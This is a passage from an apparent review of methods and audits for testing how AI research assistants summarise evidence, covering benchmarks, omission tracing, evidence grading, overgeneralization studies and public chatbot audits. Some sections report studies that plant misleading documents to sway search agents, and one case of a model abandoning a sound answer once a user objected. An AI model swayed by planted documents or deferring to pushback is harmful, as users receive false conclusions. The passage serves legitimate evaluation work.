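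| Qwen3.8 Max, with its own web search | 37% | 31% | 44% | 3,091 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32% | 30% | 35% | 630 |

Longer reports have more room for required facts, but length explains only part of the difference between models. Perplexity's reports were five times as long as Grok's and covered less. When seven models were asked for reports of about 1,200 words on 24 of the questions, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 17 points to 11.

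Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points higher with the researchers' tool than with its own web search. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how the two setups explore a subject. A simpler explanation is that their tool searched only Wikipedia, which was also the source of the required facts.

Claude's score of 57% doesn't mean it left out 43% of what a reader needed, because four-fifths of the facts are three links away from the starting article and a sensible writer might omit many of them. When a different model, Kimi K2.6, built the questions and lists for ten cases, the scores of the four agents tested fell by 12 to 18 points. Claude Opus 5 stayed first, but its lead narrowed. The absolute scores therefore depend heavily on which model writes the list.

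The rankings are more trustworthy. Three experts rated 72 of the reports, and the overall scores ranked reports on the same question much as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for a simple count of facts. But *DRBench Pro* measures coverage of a subject, not of evidence for and against a claim, so a one-sided report could still score well.

### A search for 102 known articles

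In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) started with 102 articles that people had found in an earlier systematic search. All of them mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe; 18 discuss it substantially and 84 mention it only in passing. The researchers asked five tools to find as many of these articles as possible.

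Codex found 42 articles, ChatGPT Deep Research 40, Gemini Deep Research 16, Claude Code 15, and the web version of Claude 7. Together, the five tools found 57 different articles. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial articles, so every search missed important articles.

Access to the articles was a large part of the problem. After a researcher logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79. Logging in provided subscriptions and also got the tools past websites that had blocked them, so the test can't separate the two effects. Blocking clearly mattered in some cases. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before the login.

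The researchers then gave three tools all 102 articles and asked each to synthesize the literature. Any article missing from a synthesis was therefore one the tool had received but not cited.

| Tool | All 102 articles cited | The 18 substantial articles cited | Share of its citations that were substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79 (77%) | 18 (100%) | 23% |
| NotebookLM | 41 (40%) | 16 (89%) | 39% |
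| Codex | 27 (26%) | 13 (72%) | 48% |

Counting every article equally makes Codex look three times worse than Claude Code, although most of the articles Codex left out only mentioned the topic in passing. The five substantial articles it missed are a more serious gap. Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, but it did so by citing most of the collection, and a tool that listed everything would get perfect coverage without selecting anything. Two experts rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written them. One preferred Claude Code's, and the other narrowly preferred Codex's.

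This test also shows why people should set the weights. When the three tools sorted the articles themselves, they correctly labelled all 18 substantial ones but also labelled 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial.

The study covers one topic, with one run per tool, so small differences between tools may be due to chance. The jump after the library login is probably too large to be due to chance.

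### Finding where the evidence was lost

An assistant can fail to find a document, find it but not read it, or read it but not report it. With a full log, testers can look for each item from the record in the search results, the pages the assistant opened, and the answer. The table shows what testers might find in a log for the six birdsong citations.

| | Found less sick leave | Found no effect | Share with less sick leave |
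|---|---|---|---|
| In the record | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| In the search results | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Opened | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Reported | 6 | 0 | 100% |

The 30% coverage is the product of the fractions of studies kept at each of the three steps: 15/20 × 9/15 × 6/9 = 0.30. The search results were only slightly unbalanced. Most of the imbalance arose later, when the assistant opened 7 of the 10 studies that found an effect but only 2 of the 5 that didn't, and then reported neither of those two, so a better search engine would have improved this answer only slightly. Because these counts are small, testers should combine several runs before they attribute the imbalance to any one step.

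*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of two models on about 400 questions from four benchmarks. The models had a search tool and a tool for opening pages. GPT-5, acting as judge, labelled what went wrong. The table groups GPT-5's labels by the three places where evidence can go missing.

| Where the evidence was lost | What the model did | GPT-5-mini | MiroThinker-30B |
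|---|---|---|---|
| Never found | Stopped too early | 174 | 18 |
| Never found | Used poor search terms | 67 | 79 |
| Never found | Kept following irrelevant pages | 5 | 26 |
| Found but not read | Relied on the short extracts in search results | 38 | 34 |
| Read but not used | Ignored evidence it had retrieved | 6 | 50 |

GPT-5-mini mostly stopped searching too soon. MiroThinker kept searching but was much more likely not to use what it had found. Telling both models to search for longer would therefore probably help GPT-5-mini more.

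The judge may have been too strict about early stopping. On one benchmark, GPT-5-mini answered 41 of 100 questions correctly, but the judge found only 19 runs free of errors, so at least 22 of the runs it marked as having an error still gave the right answer. Most of these questions also had a single correct answer, which gives an agent a clear point to stop. An agent describing a body of evidence has no such point, so it may lose evidence in different places.

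Many assistants show users only part of their log. Testers can still investigate omissions by giving the assistant all the documents, as Al Kalbani and colleagues did. If the answer still leaves out an important study, the search wasn't the only cause. But the long input may create other problems, because the assistant has to read far more than it would normally open.

### Every summary leaves something out

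The toolkit sensibly counts an omission as a fault only if it makes the answer inaccurate or misleading. Every summary omits most of its sources, and a test that punished every omission would reward long, tedious answers. Testers can apply the rule by adding the missing fact to the answer and asking whether a reader would now draw a different conclusion. The fact that only 29 weather events had enough data would change the conclusion a great deal, unlike one more article that mentions the Spanish plume in passing.

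Lack of space seldom justifies this type of omission. "Twelve of 20 studies found less sick leave; eight found no effect" covers all 20 studies in 12 words. The answer that cited six positive studies was longer and less informative.

The objection is stronger when people disagree about which facts are important. A manager deciding whether to buy speakers may not care about the date of the latest study, but a researcher planning a new study will. Testers should base the list on the question the user asked, publish the list with the results, and have someone who knows the subject write an answer as long as the assistant's. If that person's answer covers 75% of the list, an assistant that covers 70% has done well.

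## Judging whether an answer conveys the strength of the evidence

An answer can mention every important study and still make the evidence sound stronger or weaker than it is. "Birdsong cuts sick leave" and "birdsong may cut sick leave" could cite the same 20 studies. To tell which wording is right, testers need to grade the evidence and the wording on the same scale.

### Grading the evidence and the wording

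The usual scale in medicine is GRADE, which Cochrane and many guideline panels use. Reviewers grade the whole body of evidence on an outcome, such as sick leave, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't assign people to treatments, normally starts at low. Reviewers lower the grade for flawed methods, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, signs that some studies went unpublished, and studies whose subjects or conditions differ from those in the question. They can also raise it, for example when the effect is very large.

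| Grade | What it means | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| High (4) | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate | "Birdsong reduces sick leave" |
| Moderate (3) | The true effect is probably close, but could be quite different | "Birdsong probably reduces sick leave" |
| Low (2) | The true effect may be quite different | "Birdsong may reduce sick leave" |
| Very low (1) | The estimate is hardly a guide at all | "The evidence is very uncertain" |

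Suppose all 20 birdsong studies were randomised trials, so the evidence starts with a grade of high. If each study had only a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, we would expect about 12 of the 20 to find it, so a split of 12 to 8 would not be a sign of disagreement and would not lower the grade. But if the eight studies that didn't find it were precise enough to rule out a useful fall in sick leave, the results do disagree, and the grade drops to moderate. If the studies also lasted only three months and the user wants to play birdsong permanently, the grade drops to low, and "may reduce" is the right wording.

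Testers in other fields can use the same four levels but need their own rules for assigning them. For a historical event, the level might depend on how close the witnesses were to the event and whether their accounts are independent.

Next, two people who haven't seen the evidence grades should grade the wording of each claim. The tester then calculates

overstatement = grade of the wording − grade of the evidence.

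The example below has five claims from each of two assistants.

| Grade of the evidence | Assistant A's wording | Assistant B's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average overstatement | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Average gap, ignoring the sign | 1.2 | 0.8 |

B looks better on both averages, but it wrote "may" every time, so its wording doesn't show readers which claims have the best support. In the nine pairs of claims whose evidence grades differ, A used stronger wording for the better-supported claim five times and equal wording four times, while B used equal wording in all nine. Testers should report this comparison along with the averages, or they will reward an assistant that hedges every claim.

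Whoever grades the evidence shouldn't rely on abstracts alone. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly different sections of papers stated their main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion. An assistant that reads only abstracts could therefore report them accurately and still sound too confident.

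A model judge may also misjudge the wording. *Generics in science communication* reports that models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did, so models may find such statements too credible. Asking the assistant how confident it is doesn't replace grading its wording. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), a model's confidence did not reflect that some of its evidence was unreliable.

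### Five ways to misstate the strength

An answer can leave out a study's limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, quote an abstract which concluded that either of two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary omits the doses and the 26 weeks, and adds a safety claim that was not in the conclusion. To catch missing limits, testers can list who took part, what the researchers compared and for how long, then check the answer for each.

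Changing a verb is often enough to turn a claim of association into a claim of cause. Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Women with healthier habits may also have higher incomes or better medical care, which could explain some of the difference in risk. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, uses the category "False Certainty" for answers that present an uncertain or correlational result as a definite fact.

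False balance makes lopsided evidence sound evenly split. Seven of the eight trials of tarrowleaf tea, the invented migraine remedy, found no benefit. An answer that says "Some trials found that tarrowleaf tea prevents migraine, while others did not" is true, but a reader could easily assume the trials were split roughly in half. The *BMJ Open* audit in the next section found false balance in real answers.

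The opposite error is false consensus. For example, "Research shows that birdsong reduces sick leave" leaves out the eight studies that found no effect. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* argues that models could strengthen dominant views beyond what the evidence warrants, because they favour papers that are already highly cited and leave out the conditions attached to results. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the combined effect. Testers can search answers for phrases such as "research shows" and "experts agree" and check each one against the dissenting items in the record.

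Finally, an answer can state an interested party's claim as fact. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) uses as an example a Reuters article about the sweetener aspartame, in which an official of the International Sweeteners Association says that a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency relied heavily on "widely discredited research". If an assistant wrote that the review relied on discredited research and cited Reuters, a checker who only looked for those words in the source would pass the claim. The tester should record who made each claim and whether they have a stake in it, and check that the answer attributes it to them.

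### Overgeneralized summaries of research

The largest study of dropped limits is by Peters and Chin-Yee, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. The researchers classed a conclusion as "generalized" if it had at least one of three features:

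- It described a whole category without a quantity or a specific group ("parental warmth is protective").
- It put a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

They counted a summary as an overgeneralization when it had a generalized conclusion and the original did not. The table shows the share of texts with a generalized conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

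| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

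The accuracy prompt worsened results for every model tested with it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they guess that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The figures for Claude and LLaMA fit this, but with the simple prompt, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. The researchers reached most of the newer models through public websites with unknown settings, which may explain part of the difference.

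Claude's results are less reassuring than the paper suggests. The paper recommends Claude partly because Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a generalized conclusion to 22 abstracts that had none and removed one from only 2. By the formula for paired results in the section on newer sources, the share with generalized conclusions rose by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. The paper's own analysis, a regression that adjusts for other factors, fell just short of significance (p = 0.064).

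For 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad generalizations. The abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain them than the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70), but this comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The figure is also a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than the ratio of the shares of summaries that generalize. The paper also describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times as likely to generalize as the abstracts, but its table shows that 89% of the summaries and 20% of the abstracts did so, a ratio of about 4.5.

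A bigger problem is that the measure mixes serious errors with trivial ones. In one of the paper's examples, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated". This change of tense counts as an overgeneralization, just as ChatGPT-4o's switch from association to cause does, although the tense alone would change few readers' conclusions. The rates therefore don't measure how often a summary would mislead someone. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study careful but would take its conclusions "with a grain of salt". Patricia Thaine of the company Private AI, quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, recommends testing which types of claim are most prone to the problem. Reporting separate rates for changes of tense, missing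 limits and causal language would be a good start.

No one seems to have replicated the study on current models, and the newest models it tested date from early 2025. The closest later evidence is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers each, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven errors, some of which changed its assessment of how strong a paper's evidence was. But all four models often omitted things the experts had included, and a count of distortions could miss an omitted limitation.

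### When sources conflict

An assistant must decide how much weight to give each source to describe the strength of conflicting evidence. Wan and colleagues studied this with questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model two web extracts with opposite answers and asked it for a yes or no. They repeated this with many pairs, showing each pair in both orders. An extract's "win rate" is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the same answer as the extract.

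Relevance to the question had the largest effect on an extract's win rate. Adding a line that stated which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which might persuade a human reader, had little effect or lowered it. Models' ratings of how convincing each extract was had little to do with the win rates, so an assistant's explanation of why it relied on a source is poor evidence of what influenced its answer.

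This is now mostly of historical interest, because the models tested included LLaMA-2 and the first GPT-4. The test also required a yes or no, so a model could not answer that the evidence was mixed.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents that search for themselves, adding misleading documents to the sources available for 100 research tasks. A report failed only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it mentioned or rebutted it. No report failed without a misleading document, but an average of 55% did with one, across six combinations of agent software and model. Five models, including three that powered the agents, had each judged all the documents misleading when asked to check them separately. An agent may therefore miss a false document during a long task even if its model can spot it when asked.

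Zhu and colleagues found that documents that looked more authoritative generally misled the agents more often. This seems to conflict with the finding by Wan and colleagues that style hardly matters. Appearance may have had more influence here because Zhu and colleagues wrote every document to fit its task, so the agents could not choose between documents by relevance. The study also used newer models.

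*DRNoise* (2026) used 100 questions that an agent could answer only by combining several records. The researchers ran each question with the true records alone and then with one added document that stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that did well without the document. A useful measure for other testers is

deference = questions on which the agent switches to the planted answer / questions it answered correctly without the document.

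In one run, GPT-5.4 answered 81 questions correctly without the false document and changed its answer on 68 of them when the document was included, so its deference was 68 / 81 = 84%. It had found at least some true records every time. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. GPT-5.4 can usually weigh the evidence when it has all the records, but it tends to accept a ready-made answer before it has gathered and compared enough of them.

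Both tests are harsher than ordinary use. In *DRNoise*, the documents stated only the false answer outright, and accuracy rose from 12% to 63% when the researchers added a document that stated the true one. Both tests are also one-sided, so testers should add cases in which the summary is right and an older record is wrong.

### Stating a conclusion or laying out the positions

So far, the tests assume that a good answer states how strong the evidence is. People disagree about whether it should also state a conclusion.

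Those who want the assistant to state a conclusion can argue that the user asked for one. Someone with migraine who asks about tarrowleaf tea wants to know whether it works, and is unlikely to read eight trials. If seven of the eight found no benefit, an answer that only sets out the case for and against leaves out the most useful thing the assistant could tell the user. It may also suggest that the question is still open, which would be another form of false balance.

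One argument for laying out the positions is that assistants are often wrong about where the evidence points. The models that Polzak and colleagues tested often disagreed with the reviewers even when given the right studies. An assistant can repeat a mistake to millions of people, far more than a single doctor could mislead. Readers have some chance of noticing the mistake if they see the evidence on each side. Experts also weigh the same studies differently, and an assistant that picks one weighting hides that choice.

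The second approach still requires judgement, because the assistant has to decide which positions to include and how much space to give each one. Giving half of the answer to the single positive tarrowleaf trial would be a bad judgement.

### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, includes a principle called "Seek the truth together". It says models should help users make their own decisions, which involves "avoiding steering users with an agenda, defaulting to objectivity". According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules in that edition include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, and users and developers can override many of the Spec's defaults, so a product built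 on an OpenAI model may behave differently from ChatGPT without breaking the Spec. OpenAI revises the document, so testers should quote the edition in force at the time of the test.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as reasons not to let models choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. That passage is about instructions rather than evidence, but the same concern could support laying out the positions on a question.

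Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) includes requirements that support each side. It says Claude should be "calibrated" and not express "more or less confidence than it actually has". It counts "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy" as a breach of honesty. It also asks Claude to offer "balanced perspectives where relevant" and be cautious about promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people that it could make their opinions more alike. On political topics, Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This implies that Claude needn't do so where a consensus exists, but someone still has to decide whether there is one.

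Under the constitution, Claude's uncertainty should follow the evidence even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. If testers treat the official position as correct in their reference record, they will mark an answer that departs from it as an error even when the evidence justifies the departure. They should therefore grade the evidence itself in the record and list official positions separately.

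### What a test can settle

A test can check whether either type of answer describes the evidence correctly, and it can also measure what readers conclude. Testers could give some readers a conclusion, others the positions, and a third group a conclusion with the tally of studies behind it, then ask everyone which position the evidence supports and how sure they are. Comparing the replies with the graded record would show which format gives readers the most accurate understanding of the evidence.

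A test can measure how many mistakes each answer format causes and still may not settle which format is better. Suppose 1,000 people read answers to 100 questions. When the assistant states a conclusion, it is right on 80 questions and everyone believes it, so readers reach 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 wrong conclusions. When it lays out the positions, 65% of readers get each question right, so they reach 100 × 350 = 35,000 wrong conclusions. But when the assistant states a conclusion, nobody is right on the 20 questions it gets wrong. When it lays out the positions, every question has 650 people who are right and could correct the rest. Choosing a format therefore requires deciding whether avoiding unanimous mistakes is worth 15,000 extra wrong conclusions.

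Many questions also mix evidence with values. A comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* suggests that models should separate the two explicitly instead of presenting "both sides". For example, if a user asks whether an office should play birdsong, an assistant could say that birdsong may reduce sick leave, though the certainty of the evidence is low, and that the decision also depends on how much the staff would mind the noise. A tester can mark the statement about sick leave right or wrong, but for the question of values can check only that the assistant left the decision to the user.

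## What audits of assistants in public use have found

Auditors put questions to the products people use and count the bad answers. Most of the headline failure rates fall between a quarter and two-thirds. But the audits count different things, and some test tasks that few users would give an assistant.

### Answers about the news

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 broadcasters put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The project team chose the questions from ones audiences had asked. Each broadcaster's journalists rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. For each criterion, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

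Of the 2,709 answers to the core questions, 45% had a significant issue on at least one criterion. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

Gemini did far worse than the other assistants overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. The last column below is the first column minus the second.

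| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant issues, but none in sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 4% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 15% |

Sourcing accounts for almost all of the gap between Gemini and the other assistants. All four had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini's 76% doesn't mean that it got twice as many facts wrong. Without Gemini, the overall figure would fall from 45% to 34%, and the sourcing figure from 31% to 18%.

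Gemini sometimes named a source without linking to it, or linked to the wrong page. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Missing links can't fully explain Gemini's sourcing problems. In the BBC's part of the study, only one answer across all the assistants lacked a direct link, yet 47% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue.

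The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so the results can be roughly compared over six months. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on this 14-point fall would be about 8 points. The share of inaccurate answers fell from 31% to 25%, but the margin there is about 7 points, so that fall could be due to chance. The BBC used paid or business versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which should, if anything, have made the later results worse. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

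### Finding one article or one fact

The Tow Center set a much narrower task. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok. Together they answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025).

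The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results, which is a good control because it shows that the articles were easy to find. But some of the publishers block the companies' crawlers, so a tool that obeyed the block could not have read the article. It should then have declined to answer, but the tools seldom did. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Search, the only tool that answered all 200 of its queries, was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%.

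Few people ask an assistant to trace a quotation, so the 60% figure is a poor estimate of how often ordinary news answers are wrong. It is more relevant to publishers who want to know whether a tool will credit them, which a licensing deal with the AI company did not guarantee.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) also tested recall of specific details and got much better results. Over 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC news in six languages and gave them to six models with search turned on. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

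The format explains part of this success. Each question had five options, so guessing at random would score 20%. With search off, models still scored 51% to 61% on events after their training data ended, so the options must have helped them work out many answers. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average. All the models did worst in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89% to 91% elsewhere, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Over 70% of the errors came from failing to retrieve the right source.

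Accuracy fell much more when the question contained a subtle mistake of the kind a user might make from memory. Models that were right on 88% to 96% of well-formed questions scored 19% to 70% on these. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

### Health and political questions

The *BMJ Open* audit of April 2026 rated 49.6% of 250 health answers as problematic. It tested products from February 2025 with adversarial prompts, so the figure doesn't show how they would answer a neutral question about a treatment. In the study by Kouzy and colleagues, unsafe responses were nearly three times as common when the user opposed the evidence, so the prompts could easily account for a large part of the 49.6%. The false balance that the audit found is still a fault, because an even-handed answer will mislead precisely those users who lean towards a quack remedy.

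Just Facts, which describes itself as a research and educational institute, conducted an audit that was reported in August 2026. Its president, James Agresti, presents the results in *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), published by Issues & Insights, a commentary site founded by former editorial writers of *Investor's Business Daily*. Just Facts has made public a plan written before the test, the questions, the assistants' replies and an appendix with the grading. Four of the five academics it asked to review the study did so, all favourably.

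Just Facts put 100 multiple-choice questions about US public policy to paid versions of ChatGPT (5.5), Gemini (3.1 Pro), Grok (4.3) and Claude (Opus 4.7). It designed each question to draw out a falsehood common on the political left or right. The assistants gave 74 false answers out of 400 and supplied 419 sources:

- 104 were pages that don't exist, of which 86 had left no trace in the Internet Archive or Google.
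- 77 didn't answer the question.
- 18 were about something else.
- 15 stated the opposite of the assistant's answer.
- 13 were false, in Just Facts' judgement.

That leaves 192 valid sources, or 46%. ChatGPT did best with 57% and Grok worst with 32%. Of the 315 pages that exist, 61% were valid. A citation check like the one described earlier would probably also pass the 13 false sources.

A quarter of the addresses did not lead to a page, far more than in the studies by Onweller and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues. This may be because Just Facts uploaded all 100 questions in one spreadsheet. An assistant working through such a list may fill in many addresses from memory instead of searching for each one. Gemini couldn't read the file and at first answered questions that weren't in it. The 46% is fair evidence of how assistants handle a long batch of work, but asking one question at a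 time could give a very different rate.

The political result is weaker than the publicity suggests. McDonald and Miller (2026), in *Alarming study finds top chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods*, reported it for Fox News as a finding about leading chatbots in general, but only ChatGPT's gap between the two types of question was statistically significant, as Agresti acknowledges. The published percentages and the total of 74 errors are consistent with 67 questions about falsehoods from the left and 33 about falsehoods from the right. ChatGPT's 94% on the second group would then mean two errors in 33 questions, a small number to base a comparison on.

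Just Facts also wrote the answer key, which matters when people disagree about how to weigh the evidence. One follow-up question asked Claude whether more people died in the vaccine group or the placebo group of the main Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 trials. The correct answer in the key was "about the same", because the death rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group but the difference was not significant. Claude answered "vaccine" and added that later real-world evidence had overwhelmingly reversed the finding. Agresti counts this addition as a falsehood from the left because he ranks randomised trials above observational data. But only 0.1% of each group died, which is too few deaths to show whether the vaccines raised or lowered mortality, so later evidence is clearly relevant. A reference record would keep this dispute about the weight of the evidence separate from the facts of the trials.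 Claude conceded as soon as Just Facts objected, which is more worrying than its original answer.

Forum AI, a startup founded in 2025, released a larger study in May 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok over 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error, and Grok's rate was almost 52%. AI judges graded the answers, and Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports 86% agreement between them and a consensus of experts. It also reports an error rate of about 30% over all topics. If the judges had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.86 for factual errors, the correction from the section on automated judges would lower that 30% to 22%. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the data.

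### False claims in circulation

In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a trial in which its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 a neutral question about each claim they were about to fact-check. They asked again after publishing the fact-check. In five months they recorded 39 major errors.

Full Fact's list has 39 entries, each of which can cover up to four models, and it describes 67 wrong answers in all. These figures don't give an error rate, because Full Fact did not publish the number of questions. Most of the wrong answers concern pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated image of a damaged Ryanair window that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as real.

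In the second round of questions, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected themselves once the fact-check was online. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro still said that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, repeatedly tests chatbots on false claims. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated 10 such claims more than 28% of the time. According to The Next Web, the figure for August 2025 was 35%, up from 18% a year before. That rise may partly reflect chatbots answering more questions, since the EBU report quotes NewsGuard as finding that the share they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0% over the same period. Among the questions they did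 answer, the share with a false claim rose less, from 18 / 69 = 26% to 35%. If every other answer was a correct debunking, correct debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65% of all questions.

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on foreign propaganda and found that they debunked it about three-quarters of the time. Unlike most audits, the test also compared chatbots with what people would otherwise use. Chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

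### Why the percentages can't be averaged or ranked

| Audit | Date of test | What it tested | Who graded | What the result counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, first round | December 2024 | Four assistants, 362 answers | BBC journalists | Answers with a significant issue | 51% |
| *BMJ Open* | February 2025 | 250 health answers | Researchers | Problematic answers | 49.6% |
| Tow Center, in Columbia Journalism Review | Published March 2025 | Eight search tools, 1,600 queries | Tow Center researchers | Queries answered incorrectly | Over 60% |
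| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | Four free assistants, 2,709 answers | Journalists at 22 broadcasters | Answers with a significant issue | 45% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 11 chatbots, 10 false claims | NewsGuard | Answers that repeat the claim | Over 28% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Six models, 12,600 answers | Software with an answer key | Wrong choices | 4% to 31%, by model |
| Full Fact, trial | From February 2026 | Five models | Fact-checkers | Major errors | 39, with no total |
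| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Four chatbots, over 3,100 questions | AI judges | Answers with a factual error | About 30% |
| Just Facts, in Issues & Insights | Published August 2026 | Four paid chatbots, 419 sources | Just Facts | Missing or invalid sources | 54% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Published August 2026 | Chatbots, 30 false stories | NPR | False stories not debunked | About 25% |

Averaging this column would be meaningless because some rows count answers and others count sources. The same set of answers can also produce several of these figures. In the EBU study, 81% of answers had some kind of issue, 45% had a significant issue and 20% had a significant accuracy problem. In the Just Facts study, 19% of answers were false but 54% of sources were invalid.

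The choice of questions affects the results just as much. Among the EBU's core questions, the share of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing was 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. A team could roughly halve or double its headline figure by choosing different news stories.

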